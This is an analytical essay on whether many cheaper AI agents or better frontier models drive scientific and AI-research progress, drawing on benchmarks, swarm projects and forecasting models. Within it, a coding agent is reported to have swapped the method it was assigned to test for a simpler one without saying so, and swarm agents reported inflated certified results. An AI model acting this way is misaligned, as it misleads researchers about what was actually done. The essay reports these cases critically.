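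About one change in 35 was useful, which is a good success rate when a failed attempt takes five minutes. Most of the useful changes adjusted constants or made similarly small repairs. Karpathy said they were real improvements he had missed when working by hand, but not ground-breaking research. A few only changed the random seed, which sets the model's starting values, so some of the measured gain may have been luck.

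### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers harder problems, including the hundreds of Paul Erdős's that are still open. These range from neglected puzzles to questions that have defeated leading mathematicians. Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said that AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". By his count, AI had helped to solve fifty-odd, and about six hundred remained open.

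Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They can clear the low walls, but the higher ones are out of reach until there is a better model. The tools rarely make partial progress that someone else could build on. His description supports the case for better models, but also the case for making many attempts. Many of the easy problems had probably stayed unsolved because no expert had time for them, and AI systems could make the attempts that experts hadn't.

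Experience with GPT-5 Pro suggests one reason why repeated attempts stop helping. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found that models working on Erdős problems trusted existing methods too much. Published mathematics seldom explains why an obvious approach fails, so the models had little chance to learn this. If every copy of a model has the same gap, running more copies will only repeat the same failed approach.

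In September 2026, Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test compared four strong models on 68 open Erdős problems. With an equal budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other three solved none. After far more spending, Astra reportedly reached five, leaving at least 63 unsolved. The equal-budget result only weakly favours the frontier model, because if all four models had been equally good, there was still a one in four chance that both solutions would come from the same model. The additional spending produced more solutions than the equal-budget test did, so the number of attempts mattered even for the strongest model.

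The clearest case for frontier models is a result from May 2026. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, which held that a given distance can't occur much more often between points in a plane than it does in certain grids. The model built a family of counterexamples with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. OpenAI published the result with remarks by the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Noga Alon.

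This was a breakthrough in that it solved a long-standing problem, and no moderately capable system is known to have done anything comparable. A weaker model might still find the same idea once in 100,000 attempts. People could not realistically check that many long arguments by hand, so the weaker model would need a proof checker as well as a large budget.

Stronger models can also need few attempts. Jeannot describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model when it came out in February 2026, solved a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The model took about thirty explorations over a few hours. Knuth had already found and defined the problem.

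On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them. Even when a Lean proof is valid, people must still confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and interesting. So 722 is an upper limit on the number of discoveries, and the true number may be much lower.

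Several systems can share the work on one result. The finite field Kakeya problem asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction by search, but proving that it worked required the stronger reasoning of Deep Think, a Google system. AlphaProof, Google's system for formal proofs, then translated the proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues present this combination as a model for future research.

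### Discoveries that need a laboratory

Biology has fewer clear tests of one model against another, because every candidate needs an experiment. In 2026, *Nature* published papers on Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and on Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both systems generate hypotheses and propose experiments. Blekhman reports that they did in hours reading and analysis that would usually take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, but the treatment has not yet been shown to work in patients.

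Co-Scientist evaluates its hypotheses in ordinary language, while AlphaEvolve scores its candidates by running code. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper argues that automatic scoring keeps a model's false claims from misdirecting a search, so the search can continue for many steps. A system like Co-Scientist can address far more questions, but its own evaluations aren't reliable enough to guide thousands of rounds of search.

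People also had to make Robin's plans practical. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had proposed a test with freshly prepared human eye cells and fragments of light-sensitive cells. The laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead, because they were available and quicker.

Robin ranked its candidate drugs by scientific rationale and supporting literature, and its developers checked the ranking against experts' preferences, but nobody tested whether higher-ranked drugs worked more often. The same reader proposed testing this by including two or three low-ranked candidates in each round of experiments.

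That experiment would also help laboratories choose between models. If a laboratory can test only ten drugs, a thousand extra suggestions from a cheap system are worth little unless they are ranked well. A stronger model might be well worth its price for the ranking. But if low-ranked drugs succeed as often as high-ranked ones, better reasoning isn't improving the choice, and the laboratory should spend its money on more tests.

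It can also be hard to tell how much credit the AI deserves for a discovery in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, its data may have contributed more than the model's reasoning, and a weaker model with the same data might have reached the same conclusion.

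Some biological problems need no new measurements. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, and raised the best score from 0.64 to 0.71. They could make 25,600 attempts because a computer scored them. In biology, a moderately capable model seems to have its best chance on problems where the data already exist and there is an agreed way to score the analysis.

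### Running a whole research project

Somebody had already chosen the problem for each of these systems. Trehan and Chopra instead tried to automate the writing of a machine-learning paper from the idea to the final text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code. These were strong models in 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is only moderately capable by today's standards, so the experiment is a fair guide to what such systems can do.

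The system started from more than 135 papers, and the researchers selected four ideas after consulting the original authors. Three of the four projects failed. In one, a training run was taking too long, so the coding agent replaced the new method it was supposed to test with a simpler standard one. In others, it used familiar software instead of what the instructions required. Trehan and Chopra also blame weak research taste, particularly in designing experiments.

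The fourth project produced a paper on why one method of detecting harmful requests to AI models fails. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper. The human reviewer found the work technically sound but narrow. People had edited the text in two rounds, partly to tone down exaggerated claims.

More attempts would have produced more papers, but someone would have had to notice when a project's original idea had been dropped without acknowledgment. Unlike a nearly optimal circle packing, the three failures were not close to success.

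### Can AI find new explanations?

None of these discoveries clearly introduced a concept that changed which problems people pose. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the ability to introduce such a concept. It uses 26 unsolved or partly solved problems, mostly in neuroscience and astrophysics, developed with scientists. An agent receives a puzzling observation and a simulator for running experiments, and has four hours to propose a mechanism, both as an explanation and as a working program.

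Predictive accuracy measures how well the program fits data the agent hasn't seen. The insight score is the share of 306 questions that the mechanism helps to answer, such as why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched. Two AI models grade the insights. A mechanism can also fail by breaking a basic scientific constraint.

| Model | Cost | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems with a broken constraint (of 26) |
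|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $23.96 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $24.62 | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $17.56 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.23 | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | $7.19 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $1.24 | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 |
| Human scientists | – | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

The best models predict almost as well as the mechanisms that human scientists have found, but they explain much less. Geng and colleagues observed that agents focused on raising the score. They seldom ran experiments to find out what they didn't know and explored few alternatives in depth.

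The more expensive models did not all score much higher on insight. GPT-6 Astra cost about twenty times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash and predicted far better, but its insight score was only five points higher. Claude Fable 5.1, which cost about as much as Astra, scored 18 points higher than DeepSeek. The right frontier model therefore has a real advantage on these problems, but being at the frontier isn't enough by itself.

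The gap between AI and people is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Many of the questions came from insights scientists had already reached, which favours the human mechanisms, and those scientists had much longer than four hours. The open-weight models also used different agent software from the closed ones, which may partly explain why they did worse.

A laboratory could buy 19 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash for the price of one with Fable 5.1, and one of the 19 might contain a better explanation. The graders could recognise it because experts had listed the insights to look for, but a laboratory working on a new problem would have no such list.

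Jeannot proposes a more demanding test, which is whether an AI given all the scientific data available up to 1905 would discover special relativity. Jeannot doubts that current models could, because they recombine what they have learned, and relativity required physicists to abandon their existing ideas of space and time. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture shows that recombining known ideas can achieve more than many people expected, but it answered an old question within the existing mathematical framework.

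The test would be difficult to run fairly. Today's texts contain the answer, but a model trained only on texts from before 1905 would have far less to learn from and might fail because it was a poor model in general. Grading would also need care, because a model could reproduce the central equations without making Einstein's discovery. Hendrik Lorentz had published those equations by 1904 while still believing in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light.

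If thousands of copies of a weaker model took the test, one might well suggest, among thousands of other proposals, that time passes differently for different observers. But Lorentz's theory and Einstein's made the same predictions, so no experiment in 1905 could have shown which was better. Somebody would have had to see that Einstein's explanation was simpler and would lead further.

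## Does organising many agents add more than running many separate attempts?

Agents that read, criticise and extend each other's work, as human scientists do, might reach results that none would reach alone. Thousands of copies of a model working separately on the physics of 1905 couldn't build on one another's proposals in this way. Sharing doesn't guarantee a large gain, though, since evolutionary search usually did little better than independent attempts in Oved and colleagues' tests.

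Two philosophers, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), make the strongest case for groups in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from teams of AI agents that think differently rather than from one superintelligent model. A diverse team searches more widely, because a method that stalls for one member may work for another. It also takes longer to settle on an answer, which can keep a correct minority view alive. Most researchers once blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived only because a few people kept working on it. In a team, some members can also follow the evidence closely while others pursue long shots, as the Wright brothers did.

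Disagreement is hard for people because they have to manage personal tensions as well as arguments. Singer and Garzino Demo expect disagreement among AI agents to require little more than computation.

### What the formal results assume

Singer and Garzino Demo argue from history and from mathematical models of groups, not from experiments on AI agents. In the best-known model, by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), each problem-solver improves a solution until it gets stuck, and then another takes over. Hong and Page proved that a randomly chosen group can outperform a group of the best individuals. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are nearly identical, much like copies of one frontier model, so they all get stuck in the same places.

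The proof also assumes that all the solvers agree on how good each solution is, and that for every solution except the best one, at least one solver in the pool can improve it. The group therefore has a perfect verifier and can solve any problem. Forecasters disagree about whether weaker systems can solve the hardest problems at all, and the theorem can't settle that disagreement because it assumes they can.

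The claim about slower agreement relies on models by Kevin Zollman (2007, 2010). His simulated scientists test whichever of two methods looks better and see some of their colleagues' results. If everyone sees all the results, a few unlucky ones can lead the whole community to abandon the better method. Communities that share results less widely settle on the better method more often but take longer. This supports diversity but not close coordination, because a laboratory could get much of the benefit by running several groups separately and comparing their results at the end.

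Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) provide better support for organising agents. In their model, scientists explore a landscape where height represents the importance of a finding, and those who avoid ground others have covered help the community discover more. Agents can avoid covered ground only if they have a record of what the others have tried, which separate attempts lack. But the model's landscape consists of smooth hills, so anyone who finds a slope can reach the top just by climbing. In real science, a correct new theory may look worse than the old one for years.

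### Why copies are not a diverse team

A laboratory can make copies of one model behave differently by adding randomness to their output or giving them different roles. Singer and Garzino Demo think both help. But if the model's training data left out some chemical interaction, a copy prompted to act as a critic will probably miss it too. So Singer and Garzino Demo also recommend combining models with different training data and designs, because their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

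The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate when agents vote or average their judgements. If the errors of *n* agents have an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgement is worth that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. However many agents take part, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Number of agents | Independent votes if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
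| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

Measured error correlations between AI judges are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two of its judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. At those correlations, no matter how many judges were added, a panel of near-copies would be equivalent to at most about 2.7 independent judges, and a panel of different models to at most about 4.2.

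The formula applies to averaging judgements, not to finding one success. If one agent in a thousand finds a proof and a proof checker accepts it, the other 999 failures don't matter. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts on average, and the correlation between attempts at the same problem is 0.1. If success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice, 1,000 attempts per problem would solve about 35% of problems, compared with about 10% for ten independent attempts and nearly all for 1,000 independent attempts. Correlation therefore makes extra attempts less useful, but it reduces their benefit far less in a search with a good verifier than in a vote.

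### Do different models have different ideas?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety a mixture of models provides. They gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten hypotheses extending each paper. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

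Bisht and colleagues attribute the similarity between hypotheses to training on human ratings, which rewards familiar answers. The models also learned from much the same literature, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Hypotheses about the same paper will always have something in common, so it would help to know how many distinct ideas ten scientists would produce. Still, a gain of about a fifth to a quarter is much less than one would hope for from ten supposedly independent sources.

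In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared AI research ideas with human papers. They used five agent set-ups and five models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 areas of science. Each run started from five related papers and a request for something novel. They measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score zero. AI ideas in the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were less varied in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. Only 10.5% posed a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% proposed a new method.

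Discussion between agents didn't widen the range of ideas. In one set-up, agents with different roles debated each proposal, and the resulting ideas were 0.541 apart, compared with 0.546 for ideas from a single prompt. The debated ideas were much further from the starting papers, at a distance of 0.382 instead of 0.265. But those agents could also search the literature, which the single prompt didn't allow, so the debate may not have caused the difference.

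The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to AI. An idea based on five papers will tend to fall between them, so a set of such ideas will be less varied than the papers. Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, at 0.518, but only its ideas resembled human papers that were cited as often as later human work. The stronger model apparently had better ideas from a smaller range. This may not hold for other kinds of work, since in Tanveer's searches the stronger model was the one that found new kinds of program.

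*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for mixed groups. The researchers asked 30 versions of 19 models for ideas on 155 scientific questions, and each model continued until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. The best, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 36 ideas per question. Groups of the five highest-scoring models, which took turns adding to a shared list, produced more than any single model. But a group with the best model from each of five companies did worse than the best model alone. The members' ability evidently mattered more than whether they came from different companies.

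These scores count ideas without testing whether any would work. In the most successful group, all five models also made a proposal at every step, so the group used far more computation than a single model. Thinking for longer helped a single model too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from about 19 to between 32 and 36 when Mathur and colleagues turned on its extended reasoning.

### When teamwork helps and when it hurts

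Tasks with definite answers provide a clearer test of organisation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across six kinds of task and nine models, in 260 combinations. Every team had the same tools and total computation as the single agent. Some teams had a manager, some exchanged messages as equals, some did both, and some worked independently. The table compares their scores with a single agent's on four of the tasks.

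| Task | Independent agents | Best communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial questions are easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. Most of the gain came from dividing the work, and communication raised the score by only about another 15%. In Minecraft, each move depends on the one before. A single agent crafted a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and making the wall. A managed team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job was necessary, and used up its budget on messages.

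Each independent agent in this experiment had only part of the budget, and the system joined their answers without choosing the best. The table therefore shows what communication adds to divided work, but it probably understates what separate attempts can achieve when a test can identify a success.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. If so, moderately capable systems have more to gain from working together than frontier models do on the same task. The threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in performance.

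Which model is used probably matters more than how its work is organised. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the software that organised its work accounted for 1.5%.

### A million steps without a mistake

Organisation can make a modest model extremely reliable if the task splits into small enough pieces. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), so a model that made one mistake in every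 thousand moves would almost certainly fail.

Their system used fresh agents for every move. Each agent received the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new arrangement. Agents kept voting on each move until one answer led by k votes. The system threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from muddled reasoning. If each vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of completing s moves without a mistake is

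(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If 99% of votes are right, the chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero with one vote per move. It rises to about 34% if voting on each move continues until one answer leads by three votes, and to about 99% with a lead of four. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks remain affordable. GPT-4.1 mini was right more than 99% of the time, and a lead of three was enough for it to solve the puzzle without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake, because the system must still run a model for every move.

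Voting worked because the mistakes were mostly random. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. But AI judges often make the same mistakes, and extra votes can't correct a mistake that most voters share. According to the formula, if fewer than half of the votes are right, requiring a larger lead makes failure more likely.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and each agent could get everything else it needed from the arrangement of the disks. Researchers working on an open problem don't have a list of steps. The decisive idea may occur to only one agent in a thousand, and a majority vote would discard it. But once somebody has a plan for a long calculation, cheap agents might carry it out very reliably.

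### What swarms have produced

The most impressive results from large groups of agents, often called swarms, have come from frontier models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two in mathematics. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which says that certain points called zeros all lie on one line. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that more than 66% of them lie on that line, up from a previous best of about 42%. It generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. A computer has checked the proof in Lean.

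In September, about 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They produced a proof that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the proof when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it.

Nobody has reported spending the same computation on separate attempts, so it isn't clear how much the coordination contributed. A much smaller group came close to the fluid result. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted proofs of similar breakdowns in two related systems of equations. They had worked with commercially available agents for about a year.

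Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own swarms. They gave agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Most of the work came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with some earlier results from GPT-5.6 Sol. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000 at per-token prices.

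The agents were only lightly organised. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and models from one company checked some of the work by the other company's models. Gusev and Bernal Neira had previously built more elaborate tools, with people directing each stage, and decided that the structure mostly hindered the work. This is only their impression, because they didn't directly compare the two approaches.

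Within weeks, the swarms had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of catalysis experiments, but no one has carried these out. Some drafts claim to settle published conjectures, but Gusev and Bernal Neira think most of the work is of ordinary importance. It is closer to progress through many small steps than to solving a famous problem.

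It is too early to say how much of this will survive review. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked part of it and found no major scientific error there. Lean has verified some of the proofs, but Gusev and Bernal Neira have not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts. The agents found some serious mistakes themselves. They had reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, but an audit by another agent showed that their checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the number claimed in the final draft is 203.

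Other projects suggest that careful review can rule out many proposed solutions. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an AI search through 700 Erdős problems that flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that received a grade, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to test whether they do.

One person spending three working days on each potential paper or experimental programme would need more than seven months to review what the swarms produced in a few weeks. Adding more agents of the same quality would mainly increase the backlog of unreviewed work.

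## In AI research itself, does the number or the quality of researchers set the pace?

In AI research, a computer can check many of the results, so the main delay tends to come earlier, when running the experiments. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment has to run on chips, and every company has a limited supply. Extra agents don't increase that supply, while a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips.

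AI research also differs from other fields because the systems it produces can do further AI research. Forecasters therefore want to know how good automated researchers must be before progress speeds up. A rapid acceleration could begin once AI matches an ordinary employee of an AI company if many average researchers are enough, but it would begin later if it requires the judgement of the best ones.

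Surveys of forecasters have tended to assume the higher standard, AI that matches top human researchers. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. In one question, it asked how likely progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the median probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

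### Coding labour and research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model that treats coding labour and research taste separately. Its developers include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. Coding labour implements the experiments that taste selects. The model has one milestone for an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a later one for an AI whose taste matches the top human researcher's. In outline,

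research effort = taste × experiment throughput

experiment throughput = [α·C^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C is computing power for experiments and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. By default, L grows with the square root of the labour supplied, so quadrupling the number of coders only doubles L. The default for ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, throughput approaches a ceiling if labour keeps growing while computing power stays fixed. The developers are very unsure how high that ceiling is, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

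The table applies the formula to both ends of that interval and to a ceiling of 10, with taste and computing power unchanged.

| Coding labour | Speed-up if the ceiling is 2 | If it is 10 | If it is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 times | 1.4 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 201 |

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so replacing median taste with top taste multiplies research effort by 3.7 with no extra chips. To gain as much from coding labour, a company would need about 170 times as much of it if the ceiling is 201 and about 200,000 times as much if the ceiling is 10, while no amount would be enough if the ceiling is 2.

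The developers acknowledge that many of their parameters are intuitive guesses. They assume that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5 with the model's values, and cite a survey of only 12 people whose answers roughly fit this assumption. The model extends the rule beyond the human range, up to a limit. Without that limit, a system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have something like 50 times the median taste, and nobody knows whether such a gap is possible.

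The model may understate what the best researchers contribute. It averages taste over everyone at a company, so one exceptional researcher in a thousand hardly changes the result, even though that person might in practice set the direction for everyone else. The developers intended to replace the average but ran out of time.

Another objection supports the case for numbers. Taste may come mostly from experience with experiments, and it may go out of date as a field adopts new methods. If so, a company that ran more experiments would also develop better taste, and labour and taste wouldn't be separate inputs.

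In the model, once AI has taken over the coding, research taste largely determines the pace, because a shortage of computing power limits how much further gains in coding help. Taste alone could make progress keep accelerating if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Under Lifland's parameters from December 2025, the chance of this was 38%.

The model's calendar dates are much less stable. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can do comes more easily than the last. METR's alternative has no separate term for taste, so its date of about 2032 doesn't depend on how hard taste is to automate.

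### A slower company with no stars

Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland addressed the question by imagining three companies that have the same total computation but differ in time and staff.

| Company | Working time | Research staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 week | 800 | all about median |
| Normal | 1 year | 4,000 | the usual mixture |
| Automated | equivalent of 50 years | 200,000 | all world-class |

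They guessed that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow one achieved. The automated company has at least as large an advantage in time and talent over the normal one as the normal one has over the slow one. They therefore expected automation to make progress at least ten times as fast, and thought twenty times most likely. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup would need to explain why losing time and talent would slow progress far more than gaining them would speed it up.

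Critics replied that the slow company would fail for an irrelevant reason. Current methods suit the current ratio of people to chips, and an ordinary training run takes more than a week. A company that had always faced these limits would have spread its training over far more chips and automated much more of its tuning. It would probably still be slower than the normal company, but it is hard to guess by how much. But labour and chips have both stayed useful while the computation available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so it would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping now.

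Other critics doubted the value of so many copies, since a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over. Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate can hold even with quite a lot of duplication. If speed grew only as the number of workers to the power 0.4, which is a harsh penalty, fifty times as many workers would still make research about 4.8 times as fast, and the automated staff also work 50 times faster.

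The thought experiment changes number, speed and quality together, so it can't show whether average researchers would be enough. The AI Futures formula can roughly separate their effects. With a ceiling of 10 and the harsh penalty for duplication, an automated company staffed by median researchers would progress about 3 times as fast as the normal company, and one staffed by top researchers about 11 times as fast. With a ceiling of 201, median researchers alone would reach 11 times the normal pace. Large numbers of average researchers could therefore start a rapid acceleration if experiments are a weak constraint, but probably not if they are a strong one.

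### How many copies equal a better model?

Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could improve itself, converts researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers in small steps. He accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could equal a genius, but some number could probably equal researchers who are slightly better. In his illustration, making every researcher one standard deviation better speeds up progress as much as tripling their number, by a factor of 1.5. He assumes that each further standard deviation has the same effect, so an improvement of three standard deviations would be equivalent to having 27 times as many researchers and would make progress about 3.4 times as fast. This is close to the AI Futures Model's figure of 3.7 for top research taste.

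Davidson's model counts higher quality as additional copies, and it assumes that copies remain useful even in very large numbers. He calls both assumptions unrealistic but hopes they will roughly cancel out, because most of the "copies" stand for higher quality.

He also tried to estimate how much training a better model speeds up a company's research. His parameters implied that ten times as much effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software) makes researchers' progress 4 times as fast. A calculation from a survey of AI company researchers gave only 2.2 times. Their answers implied that a company with only top researchers would progress 2.5 times as fast as a real one and 6.25 times as fast as one with only median staff.

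These estimates differ enough to change whether a better model or more copies would help more. If the higher estimate is right, doubling a model's effective compute makes research about 52% faster, while doubling the number of copies makes it about 29% faster at the rate in Davidson's illustration. If the lower estimate is right, doubling effective compute makes research only 27% faster, slightly less than doubling the number of copies does. Davidson found it hard to believe that extra copies could help more than a better model.

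Higher ability may also help AI researchers more than human ones. A model more intelligent than any earlier researcher could find many ideas that are easy for it but that nobody before it could reach. Comparisons between human researchers would not show this effect, because other people of similar ability have already looked for the same ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how many extra copies of an AI model would match a given gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They measure AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by e^(γ × ECI), and infer from older research that γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3. One extra point on the index is therefore worth 16% to 35% more copies. The best open-weight model is on average 8 points behind the leader, so a laboratory using it would need 3 to 11 times as many copies to make up the gap. At the 71-to-one price ratio in the AISI example,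 a cheap model could be 14 to 28 points behind, or one to two years at the recent pace, and still do as much work for the same money.

This result strongly favours cheap systems, but it calls for some caution. Cunningham and colleagues note that the value of γ combines separate studies with different tasks and generations of models. Also, under the formula, enough copies can make up for any gap in ability, whereas in the apple-picking model some ideas stay out of reach however many agents search for them.

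### Why top researchers earn so much

AI companies seem to think quality matters more, since they pay enormous sums for a few researchers. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts superstar pay at more than $30 million a year, over ten times what most of their colleagues earn and several hundred times a typical postdoc's pay.

Epoch AI argues that pay gaps between researchers exaggerate differences in quality, because of what Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. A small advantage in ability can lead to a huge advantage in pay when one person's work reaches a large market and hiring more people can't make up for the lack of a better one. A researcher's improvement to ChatGPT can reach almost a billion users at once, so even a slightly better researcher can be worth much more. Top researchers are also paid more because companies compete for them and because they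 know trade secrets. If the real gap in quality is much smaller than the gap in pay, simulating a top researcher would speed up progress by much less than you would expect from their salary.

The same essay explains why more researchers are a poor substitute for better ones when computing power is scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher learns something from three of them, while a very good one learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn the same two things.

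In this example, the best researcher gets 50% more out of the same chips, which is valuable but far less than a hundredfold difference. The example also assumes that the very good researchers all have the same blind spots. If each of five researchers instead learned from two of the ten experiments at random, together they would learn from six or seven on average. People with different backgrounds probably fall between these two cases. Copies of one AI model are closer to sharing all their blind spots, so they would be a worse replacement for the best researcher than an equally able group of people.

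### Can AI models recognise good research?

Several tests have tried to measure AI's research taste directly. TastyBench, an early attempt, used 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning. Models read a summary of each paper's idea and predicted which papers would gather citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, as did some weaker open models. TastyBench describes citation speed as a flawed measure, since it depends on much besides an idea's quality.

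*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) used experts' preferences instead. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and models then predicted which proposal in each of 92 pairs an expert preferred. Claude Fable 5 was correct 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Every other model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, so its advantage appeared only with a lot of computation.

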